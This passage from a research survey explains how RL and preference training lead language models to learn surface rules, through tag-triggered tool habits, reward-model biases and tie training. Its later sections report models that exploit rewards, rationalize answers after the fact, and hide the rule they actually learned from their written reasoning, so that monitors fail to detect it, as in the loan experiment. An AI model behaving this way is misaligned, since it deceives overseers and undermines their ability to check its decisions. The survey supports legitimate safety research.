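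After training, they gave the agent each test question twice, once with the tag and once without. Because the question is the same in both versions, any systematic difference in tool use comes from the tag. After training with the search-related tags on factual questions, agents often searched the web when the same tag appeared on a maths problem:

| Tag in training | Test set | Searches with tag | Searches without tag | Difference in points |
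|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 |

The DeepMath problems resemble the maths half of the training set, while GSM8K is a different set of easier word problems, so the habit spread beyond the kind of maths seen in training. Adding a tag at test time raised searching by at most 1.8 points in agents trained on the same questions without tags. The untrained model hardly ever searched on maths problems, with or without a tag, so a test before training would not have revealed the problem.

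The web-index habit barely affected accuracy. On GSM8K, the agent was right on 83.0% of questions with the tag and 84.4% without it, even though it searched on two fifths of the tagged ones. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. This 11.8-point drop exceeds the 9.5-point rise in searching, so unneeded searches cannot account for all of it. Training on the tagged questions may also have changed how the agent worked when it did not search.

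The code-related tags had almost no such effect. On factual questions from the training source, the notebook header lowered Python use by 0.3 points and the "CODE" tag raised it by 0.7. The script line raised it by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags. On a second set of factual questions, the largest increase was 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 in the corresponding control.

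Yang and colleagues link this difference to how well the agent learned each task. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. To check whether the code tags were simply bad triggers, the researchers swapped the tags. When the maths problems, where the agent was not improving, had search-related tags, Python use did not clearly increase. When the factual questions, which the agent did learn, had code-related tags, searching on tagged maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

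In the second swap, the notebook header predicted a useful search as reliably as the web-index tag had, but the agent hardly came to depend on it. The agent could decide when to search without using any tag, because the factual questions differed from the maths problems in content. The web-index tag was probably easier to connect with searching because the pretrained model associates it with looking things up, whereas it associates the notebook header with Python. This would be another effect of ease, in this case the ease of connecting a feature with an action, since the agent could presumably detect the notebook header without difficulty.

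Each result comes from one random seed and only 30 training steps. A difference of 39 points is unlikely to be noise, but the small differences between the weaker tags are uncertain. A code-related habit might appear in a longer run if the agent began to benefit from Python.

### How strong the correlation has to be

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answer-format instruction and varied how reliably it accompanied factual questions:

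| Tagged training questions that called for search | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The habit was clear at 80% and above and nearly absent at 70% and below. Each level had only one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and the researchers leave open whether it would be the same for other tags or longer runs.

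In GPT-2's rating task, prompts that contradicted the surface feature had to make up only 5% of the training set to stop the model from relying on it. Here, the habit survived even when 20% of the tagged questions contradicted it. Much of the difference may come from whether following the surface rule reduced the reward. GPT-2 lost reward immediately when it wrote positive text for a low-rated film, whereas the agent lost none when it searched on a tagged maths problem and then solved it anyway. As Wang and colleagues point out, GRPO gives two successful rollouts for the same prompt the same advantage, even if one of them made redundant searches. A contradicting example is therefore weak evidence against a surface rule unless following the rule makes the answer wrong.

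So 80% should not serve as a general safety limit. If always choosing A is a model's best guess on questions it cannot solve, relying on a much weaker correlation can still increase its reward, as in the earlier calculation for partly predictive positions.

### A reward for necessary tool use

Since the agent paid nothing for an unneeded search, Yang and colleagues introduced a price. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, saw the question, the tool and the input sent to the tool, and judged whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call cost 0.5. If $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $u$ is the number of unnecessary calls, the total reward is

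$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,u$$

Suppose all eight GRPO rollouts for a maths problem are correct, but two of them include one needless search. With the original reward, all eight receive 1, so the group produces no update. The penalty lowers the reward for those two to 0.5. The mean is then 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.217, so the six rollouts without a needless search get an advantage of about +0.58 and the other two get about −1.73. In a group like this, a penalty of 0.1 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty matters only when the number of needless calls or the correctness of the answers also varies.

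With this reward, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of tagged maths problems. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K questions rose from 83.0% to 92.8% for the web-index tag and from 81.6% to 91.8% for the answer format.

The remedy works because the designers knew which decision to score. Their judge marks any web search on a maths problem as unnecessary, which targets the habit they had created. It would not correct a model that chooses A without using a tool. The tests of the new reward covered only maths problems, so they leave open whether the penalty discourages useful searches on factual questions, which could happen if the judge overestimates the agent's knowledge.

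### When skill protects a model and when it exposes one

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents may become more susceptible to surface cues as they get better at using a tool. The always-A experiment by Mishra and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since weaker solvers have more to gain from the shortcut and the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted it. The two findings are compatible because the action that earns the reward differs between the studies.

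Let $s$ be the share of rollouts that take some action, $q$ the expected reward when the model takes it and $m$ the expected reward when it does not. By the same reasoning as in the two-mode model of the always-A questions, the push towards the action is proportional to

$$s(1-s)(q-m)$$

On the always-A questions, the action is choosing A regardless of the problem, so $q$ is 1 and $m$ is the model's accuracy at solving the problems. A model that is better at mathematics has a higher $m$, which weakens the push toward always choosing A.

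On a tagged factual question, the action is searching, $q$ is the agent's accuracy with a search, and $m$ is its accuracy from memory. Skill at searching raises $q$ and so strengthens the push toward searching. The untrained model answered about 25% of the untagged factual test questions correctly, and the agent trained without tags answered about 55%. If most of that gain came from better searching, $q-m$ was large. For the DeepMath problems, the corresponding figures were 58.2% and 56.4%, so training gave little sign that using Python more would help.

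The tag does not affect the reward in either calculation. It is present whenever searching increases the reward, so an update that makes searching more likely on those prompts can also strengthen the connection between the tag and searching. On this account, "competence" is a misleading name for the decisive factor, because an agent that searches expertly but already knows most of the answers would have a high $q$ and a high $m$, and the tag would get little reinforcement.

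Researchers could test that prediction by training the same agent on two sets of tagged factual questions, one that it can mostly answer from memory and one that it cannot. If the gap in reward causes the unneeded searches, they should appear mainly after training on the second set. The existing comparison cannot settle the question because it involves only two tools, and mathematics and factual recall differ in too many other ways.

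### Training that makes models less distractible

Some evidence suggests that training with verifiable rewards can reduce dependence on irrelevant features. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths problems with one or two useless facts added. For example, a problem about the values of a function might also state that *a* = 7 and *b* = −5, although neither appears in the function. The drop in accuracy was measured as a percentage of the model's accuracy on the original problems.

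For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this relative drop shrank from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of GRPO on ordinary maths problems. A model that solved 60% of the original problems would solve about 37% of the altered ones with a 39% drop, and about 50% with a 17% drop.

Fu and colleagues also added "I think the answer is", followed by an incorrect answer, to the prompt. Before GRPO, this suggestion had 13.1% of its maximum possible effect on the MATH-500 problems, and afterwards it had none. The effect on ProofWriter, a set of logic questions, fell from 11.2% to 1.5%, even though the training had used only maths. On six-digit addition, however, the effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

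They proposed that the models became more robust because their answers came to depend on their written reasoning rather than on such suggestions. Across the checkpoints of two training runs, the number of tasks with this pattern tended to rise as the effect of the useless facts fell (correlation −0.68, *p* = 0.065). This result is suggestive but rests on few checkpoints.

The training method matters too. When the researchers trained copies of a base model on the same problems, the copy that imitated a stronger model's solutions scored higher on the original problems than the copy trained with GRPO, but lower on problems with useless facts.

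These results are consistent with the tool-choice and always-A experiments, because the useless facts were not set up to predict the reward. A model that uses an irrelevant number in its calculation will usually get the answer wrong, and GRPO then makes that rollout less likely. In the always-A training set, following the surface feature always gives the right answer, so GRPO reinforces it. If the questions contained useless numbers and the correct option was always A, a model might learn in a single run both to ignore the numbers and to choose A. A developer who tested only for distraction would see only the improvement.

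## Surface features in rewards learned from correct preferences

Models learned to choose option A even when the answer key had no errors. For essays and advice, the nearest equivalent to such a key is a set of comparisons in which the better response always wins. A model trained on these comparisons can still learn to favour length, a confident tone, or anything else that good responses tend to share.

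### From preference pairs to a policy

A reward model gives each response in a preference pair a number. If the winner, the response judged better, gets $r_w$ and the loser $r_l$, the usual formula for the probability that the winner wins is

$$\sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

If a reward model scores one response 1 point higher than another, it gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73% of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to the responses that were actually preferred. The label records only which response won, so a single pair is not enough to determine which of the winner's properties made it better.

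Developers then train a policy on the reward model's scores, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy earns the reward minus the KL penalty, whose strength is again β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

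Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $R$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Because of the exponential, even a small bonus for a surface feature can matter. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two equally good responses, but the longer one gets 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the longer one about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as often.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and trains the policy directly with the pairwise formula. It learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so unlike GRPO, it needs no rollouts.

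### A theorem about accurate preferences

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, analysed whether accurate preferences protect a model from surface features. They made three main assumptions:

1. A fixed list of numerical features describes each response, and the model's score is a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights.
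2. Some features determine a response's value and the rest are surface features. Changing a surface feature alone never changes which response people prefer.
3. Training changes the scores only slightly, so a straight line is a good approximation to the curve $\sigma$.

Write $\Delta\phi$ for the winner's features minus the loser's, $\mu$ for the average of $\Delta\phi$, and $\Sigma$ for the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, which records how the differences vary together. With unlimited data, the change in weights $\tilde\theta$ that training settles on satisfies

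$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Solving this for the surface features shows that they can gain weight in two ways. If winners have more of a feature on average, the first update already raises its weight. If differences in the feature correlate with differences in value, some of the weight that belongs to value shifts to the feature. The theorem states that if either condition holds, surface features end up with non-zero weight, except when the contributions cancel exactly.

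Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are properties of the source and do not depend on sample size. A second theorem splits the model's shortfall after deployment into estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and error from changed correlations, which remains. The surface weights do harm only if the surface features stop correlating with value.

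Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, summarize the result more sweepingly, writing that preference training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even when no preference is wrong and the data are unlimited. Whether that follows depends on how the labels reflect the size of a difference in value, which the summary leaves out.

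### When accurate labels are not enough

The equation above is also the solution to a least-squares problem in which the target margin between winner and loser is 2/β for every pair, however much better the winner is. A feature that shows which response is better, but not by how much, is therefore perfectly suited to this target.

Suppose the better response leads by 1 or 3 points of quality, equally often, and is always one unit longer. Putting all the weight on length gives every winner the same lead in reward, and any weight on quality would make those leads unequal. The solution therefore puts all the weight on length and none on quality, although every label is correct. The third assumption holds less well for leads of this size, but under the exact DPO loss a long training run would still tend towards giving length as much weight as quality.

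The outcome changes if the labels carry information about size. People choosing between two responses may pick the better one 60% of the time when the gap is small and 90% when it is large. If they choose with exactly the probabilities that the pairwise formula gives for the true difference in value, the contributions in the theorem cancel. Write $\theta^\dagger$ for the true weights, which are zero for surface features. When the differences in value are small, $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger$, and the solution becomes

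$$\tilde\theta = \frac{\theta^\dagger}{\beta}$$

This has no surface part. The exact loss gives the same answer with unlimited data, because the true weights then predict every choice frequency correctly. This calculation is not in the paper, but it shows that the theorem's exception includes the textbook model of preference data. It also implies that a model can learn more about value from labels that are sometimes wrong, and more often wrong when the gap is small, than from labels that are always right.

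One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. The labels depended only on the features that determine value, with some randomness. The weights on surface features overshot and then drifted downward, so stopping early would have left weight on them that further training was removing.

Real training runs do stop early, and many also penalize large weights. A penalized regression shows what such a brake does. It is only an analogy, because it predicts a numerical value directly instead of learning from pairs. Let the value equal feature 1, let feature 2 have a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1, and give both features a variance of 1. The regression chooses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to minimize the average squared error plus a penalty of $0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which leads to

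$$1.1\,w_1 + 0.9\,w_2 = 1$$

$$0.9\,w_1 + 1.1\,w_2 = 0.9$$

The penalized regression gives feature 1 a weight of 0.725 and feature 2 a weight of 0.225. Without the penalty, the weights would be 1 and 0. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so splitting the weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one, however much data there is. In the linear approximation, the β in DPO instead scales all the weights by the same factor. Weight decay and early stopping are more like the regression penalty.

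### Training on ties

The ICML paper's remedy is *tie training*. Developers add pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features, label one response in each pair the winner at random, and leave the training method unchanged.

Random labels on tied pairs train the model to rely less on surface features. If the model scores the longer response in a tied pair 1 point higher, its loss is 0.31 when the label favours the longer response and 1.31 when it favours the shorter one, an average of 0.81. A model that scores the two equally has a loss of 0.69 in both cases. Training therefore pushes the score gap towards zero, and because the two responses have the same value, it can do this only by changing the surface weights.

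In the regression, ties that differ only in feature 2 add variance to that feature that is unrelated to value. With an extra variance of 0.5, the second 1.1 in the equations becomes 1.6, and the weights become about 0.83 and 0.095. If the correlation later flips to −0.9, a one-unit rise in feature 1 raises the prediction by about 0.75 on average, compared with 0.52 without the ties.

For a simple case in which all surface features vary equally, Moya and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of the surface weight that remains:

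$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\,s}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, $\lambda$ is the variance of the surface features in those pairs, and $s$ is their variance in the ties. If the surface features have five times the variance in the ties, training with 10% ties leaves at most 64% of the surface weight, and training with 30% ties leaves at most 32%. The proof needs a further assumption, which rules out sets of ties that strengthen the surface weights indirectly.

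### Tests on a small network and on hotel recommendations

The paper's first test beyond weighted sums used a small neural network that received value and surface features only in scrambled form. On test pairs with the surface correlation reversed, its accuracy stayed near 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Making a quarter of the training data ties raised accuracy to about 70% with the larger training sets but made little difference with small ones.

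The experiment's design strongly favored using surface features. A hidden quality determined the labels, and the network received ten legitimate measurements of it, each with noise as large as the variation in quality itself. One surface input tracked quality with almost no noise. The best possible predictor for the training pairs had to use that input, so the flat 25% is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. The result is weaker evidence about a model that could compute quality exactly from legitimate features.

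In the second test, a language model could do so in principle. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined a hotel's value. Surface details such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but they correlated with it at 0.99 in training. Some runs added ties until they made up 30% of the set. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best surface details and the other got the worst. In "uninformative" ties, the surface details followed the tiny difference in value between the hotels.

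| Training data | Accuracy, correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so extra data cannot explain the 10-point difference between them in the last column. The first few ties helped most. In a separate comparison over five seeds, a set with 10% ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.1% to 75.5%, and a set with 50% ties raised it to 86.4%.

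With informative ties, reversing the correlation did less damage than removing it. This can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of value and surface features. If value has weight 1 and an exactly reversed surface feature has weight 0.5, the better hotel always scores higher. If the surface feature instead varies independently of value, the worse hotel scores higher in about 15% of pairs, assuming normally distributed differences. The pattern suggests that the ties shrank the surface weights but did not eliminate them.

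Unlike in the theory, the pretrained model may also have favoured some of the hotel details before it was trained on any preferences, because real travellers may care about a building's age or the class of a hotel chain.

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already rates the two responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used this fact to choose which ties to include when their number was limited. They trained a model on ordinary pairs, measured how strongly it favoured one side of each candidate tie, and kept the ties where the preference was strongest. On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, while 500 random ties gave 74.6%. In a second task, the safer of two responses was always the better one and usually contained more copies of an emoji. With the emoji pattern reversed,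 chosen ties gave 68.4% accuracy and random ties gave 59.3%. In both tasks, the researchers knew the surface features and could alter them without changing the value.

### Who decides that two responses are equal

Outside such tasks, somebody has to judge that two essays are equally good, which may be no easier than judging which is better. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true value is hidden and exact equality is hard to verify, but argue that near-ties are enough if the pair differs much less in value than in surface features, as the hotel ties did. Thornley and colleagues add that annotators could declare a draw, and that forcing them to choose between near-equals would be riskier because surface features are most likely to sway those decisions. They present the method as a way to prevent bad generalization from correct labels, not as a way to correct wrong labels.

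The reply is fair, but the judges' own bias limits what ties can achieve. Suppose judges treat one unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality. They will rate two responses as tied when one is a unit longer and 0.2 units worse. Training on such ties pushes the weight on length towards 0.2 times the weight on quality, not towards zero. This improves a model that overvalues length more than the judges do, but makes a less biased model worse. The follow-up paper on selecting ties leaves open how to build reliable ones.

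### Reward models that are already biased

In RLHF, correctly labelled preference pairs can still produce a wrong reward if they are confounded, for example because the better answers also tend to be longer. A reward model that learns from such pairs to favour length will score some long, bad answers above short, good ones. Training the policy on a wider range of prompts will not correct this, because the reward itself is faulty. Biased annotators can cause the same fault, so measuring a bias in a reward model does not show whether the labels were wrong or only confounded. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) as shortcuts of the confounded kind, which predict human preferences without reflecting what people want.

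Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured such biases in five reward models, most of them among the best available. They tested for length bias on grade-school maths problems by comparing an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. Padding does not make a correct answer wrong, so a reward model should rank both versions above the incorrect answer equally often.

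None of the five reward models consistently ranked correct answers above incorrect ones regardless of length. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually ranked a padded correct answer above an incorrect one. It was rewarding length, and in the second comparison the correct answer was also the longer one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

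To test for overconfidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. A hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of an incorrect one. All five models instead scored incorrect answers lower with the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not its answer is correct.

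The paper reports two further biases as new. The reward models scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the style of particular language models, and their scores depended on the order of answers, both in multiple-choice questions and in free text. The order bias resembles the always-A habit, but shuffling the options would not remove it, because the reward model would still favour the same position.

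Some of these biases are easy to reduce inside the reward model. The researchers averaged its internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation $h$ before the model computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer order without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test of reward models. It worked less well on sycophancy and sensitivity to style, perhaps because no single direction captures them.

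### How a length penalty can make a model overconfident

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of a leading reward model, one of the five in the earlier study. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

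They call this *reward bias substitution*. The earlier measurements suggest how it could happen. The reward model already gave higher scores to direct answers, and hedges take up tokens, so with a length penalty, removing hedges raised the reward in two ways. Shorter answers also leave less room for recalling facts or reasoning, which might explain some of the lost accuracy even without a shift towards confidence.

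The formula for the best policy allows a simple illustration, which is not from the paper. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's responses, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedged answers are longer. The reward for confidence stays fixed at 1 per standard deviation, and only the reward for length changes:

| Reward per standard deviation of length | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
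|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5/β | +0.5/β |
| 0 | −0.5/β | +1/β |
| −1 | −1.5/β | +1.5/β |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, and penalizing length triples it, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. The original bias towards length had been limiting that rise.

Ties can also shift a bias from one surface feature to another. If the regression includes a third feature, which also has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others, the two surface features (2 and 3) start with weights of about 0.155 each. Ties that differ only in feature 2 lower its weight to 0.057 but raise feature 3's weight to 0.199. If the ties vary both features independently, both weights fall to about 0.080. This favours ties that differ in many ways at once over ties built around one known bias.

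Ordinary checks can miss bias that has moved to another feature, because developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. A standard correction removes the score's dependence on length in that collection and leaves its measured dependence on everything else unchanged, so it is guaranteed to look successful there. The policy then learns to write different responses, in which the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or overcorrected it, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it. To distinguish them, evaluators need responses from the policy after training, with measurements of quality and of several surface features, including any found by automated search. Lamparth and colleagues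 surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough of this evidence to establish that the bias had been eliminated rather than moved.

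## Whether written reasoning reveals the rule a model learned

Most tests for a surface rule work only if somebody already suspects the right feature. Reading the model's reasoning might reveal a rule nobody suspected, since a model that has learned to choose option A might write that it is choosing A because of its position. Developers often use a *monitor*, a second language model that checks the reasoning for anything suspicious. The monitor can find a surface rule only if the written reasoning contains some sign of it.

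### How the reasoning can relate to the answer

In the juice-box question, the right answer was $2, at option D, and option A was $3. A model with a habit of choosing A could write any of these things before it picks A:

| Relation | What the model writes | How it looks to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning states the rule | A remark that the answer is usually A | Reliance on position |
| The reasoning justifies the favoured answer | A calculation with a slip in it that ends at $3 | An arithmetic error |
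| The model ignores its reasoning | A correct calculation that ends at $2 | A choice that doesn't follow from the working |

A reader can identify the rule from a single response only if the model states it. If the model justifies the wrong answer, the response looks like an ordinary mistake. If the model reasons its way to the correct answer but chooses a different one, the reader can tell that something is wrong, but has to compare many responses to notice that the model always chooses A.

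Even these differences mostly disappear on the training questions, where A is always the right answer. Correct working also leads to A, so an argument constructed to support A can be a flawless solution. A developer who read the training rollouts would see only good mathematics unless the model stated the rule.

Models sometimes state what they have learned. OpenAI researchers (Baker and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models on programming tasks with exploitable rewards, and the models typically described the exploit in their reasoning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a method that leaves the model unchanged and has a language model rewrite the prompt to raise the score. Among models that cheated often, the trained models' reasoning described the cheating less consistently than the rewritten prompts did. The paper's explanation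 is that these cheats were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so the models did not need to mention them. A rule like "choose A" is even simpler, so a model may also follow it without mentioning it. The comparison somewhat favours the prompts, because in most experiments the rewriting model was told to look for exploits, but a further test suggests that the prompts were more revealing even without that instruction.

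Inventing a justification is usually called *post-hoc rationalization*. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it to training that rewards accurate answers but doesn't reward models for basing those answers on their reasoning. ("Chain of thought" means written reasoning.) According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), models that answer wrongly and then explain tend to give wrong reasoning, even when they can reason correctly if asked to explain first. Mishra and colleagues also had models answer first in the middle stage of the always-A training, writing the letter before the reasoning.

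A model that ignores its own reasoning has not always learned a surface rule. Wang and colleagues show two responses in which a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct derives the right answer to a maths question and then names the wrong letter, though no one had planted a position bias. They suspect that training reinforced lucky guesses at the letter. But a model this small also makes simple mistakes. Among the always-A study's controls, which were trained on shuffled options, the judge found decoupling between reasoning and answer in 6% of responses from Qwen2.5-3B but 22% from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

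### Position patterns in the prompt

The best-known evidence of rationalization comes from an experiment that put a pattern much like the always-A training set in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples before each question and reordered the options so that the answer to every example was A. According to Mishra and colleagues, the models then wrote reasoning that justified A on the new question without acknowledging the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. These models predate today's reasoning models, which write much more before they answer.

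Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, repeated the test on seven reasoning models from 2025, including three Claude 4.5 models, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. They used 100 five-option questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each prompt began with 8 or 16 solved examples. In the baseline, the examples' correct answers were in random positions, and no model answered more than about a third of the test questions correctly. In the other condition, the examples' correct answers were all in the same position, either that of the test question's correct answer or the one just before it.

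The examples contained reasoning of 150 to 250 words that never mentioned a letter. Duzan and Stickland used the same text in both conditions and changed only the position of the correct answers. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the model's reasoning on the test question. Its task was easier than a developer's would be, because the researchers specified which position to look for.

The pattern changed between 10% and 34% of the answers, depending on the model and the prompt format. For six of the models, the monitor detected the pattern's influence in an average of only 5% of these changed answers, compared with 75% for Grok 3 Mini. The researchers could see only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which might have omitted mentions of the pattern, but the monitor also found almost no sign of its influence in the full reasoning of the other three of these six models.

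Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the pattern. A model that is unsure about a hard question can give a different answer on a second attempt, and in that case a monitor has no influence to find. The prompts also required most of the models to begin their reasoning with a set phrase. One version was a promise to evaluate each option on its merits, which could have discouraged remarks about position, but a blander phrase made little difference.

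In another version, Duzan and Stickland told the models which position was correct and ordered them to hide this. Despite that order, the monitor's detection rate rose to 60%, far higher than for models that had only seen the examples. One plausible reason is that a model can repeat an instruction or argue with it in its reasoning, whereas a pattern can shift the model's choice of letter without the model mentioning it.

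What a monitor can detect also depends on which text it reads. Reasoning models usually write private reasoning and then a visible response. Young (2026), cited by Mishra and colleagues, gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in its visible response. The reverse happened in 0.5%.

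Training can make a model's reasoning more informative about cues. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that let another model predict how the answer would change without the cue. A monitor's score, which combined detections with false alarms, rose by 35 points. The method does not discourage use of the cue, so a model could still follow it, with reasoning that shows this more clearly.

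### Training on a criterion that the prompt leaves out

A model can see a pattern in its prompt, but after always-A training the prompt contains no trace of the pattern, so the model could report it only by describing its own habits. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reveal a rule learned in training. They describe the work as preliminary.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses, and requested $5,000. The prompt asked the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its analysis and then recommend approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the reward depended on nationality, and the model earned the maximum reward by approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The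 content of its analysis did not affect the reward. Training used GRPO for up to 300 steps, with eight rollouts per application.

The reward on the always-A questions is confounded because honest solving also earns it. In the loan experiment, a loan officer who judges applicants by their finances would be right only about half the time. The loan experiment therefore can't show which of two equally rewarded rules a model prefers, but it does show what happens to the reasoning once a model has learned a surface rule.

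The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason for its decision. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, usually in an opening summary of the applicant.

The model's explanations gave reasons other than nationality. One pair of loan applications described a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, and differed only in his nationality. The explanation for the Canadian described the deficit as a minor concern and the loan as small compared with his income. The explanation for the American described the same loan as a significant portion of his income and the risk of default as relatively high. Either explanation could pass for a cautious judgement on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

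Arditi and colleagues also trained models on rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The models could learn almost all of these rules, but their reasoning seldom cited the deciding attribute as a reason, except when the rule was to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses. Gender appeared in about 98% of responses after training, up from about 75%, yet the model rarely used it to justify a decision. Monitoring the responses for mentions of gender would therefore have revealed very little about the rule the model had learned.

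Training tended to make reasoning that used an attribute slightly more common if responses that used it had been right more often before training, and slightly less common if they had been wrong more often. One would expect this from an update that reinforces whole rollouts. Such an update also explains why the model never began to cite nationality. A chat model trained to behave well is unlikely to write that it is rejecting somebody for being American, so training had no such reasoning to reinforce.

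These percentages depend on the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, which read one response at a time. When the rule was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned, the model's reasoning described surpluses as dangerously thin and deficits as negligible. The judge counted this as using net income, although the stated reasoning pointed in the opposite direction from the rule. The reported rates therefore probably overstate how much the reasoning revealed. However, all the results come from one 7-billion-parameter chat model, and a model trained to reason at length might reveal its rule more often.

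### Reasoning that outlives its use

If the analysis does not contain the real criterion, it may be doing no work at all. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that much of the reasoning in trained models is like a vestigial organ, a leftover from an earlier stage. In the loan task, the argument goes like this:

1. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, after writing all sorts of analysis.
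2. These rollouts earn reward, and the update reinforces the analysis along with the decision, whether or not the analysis led to it.
3. The model gradually learns to get the decision straight from the applicant's nationality.
4. From then on, rollouts with different analyses earn the same reward, and nothing pushes the model to drop phrases that it no longer needs.

GRPO makes the last step easy to quantify. If the model follows the rule 99.5% of the time during training, about 96% of its groups of eight are entirely correct and produce no reward-driven update. The experiment's KL penalty also favoured the model's original way of writing. (Both points are additions to the post's argument.)

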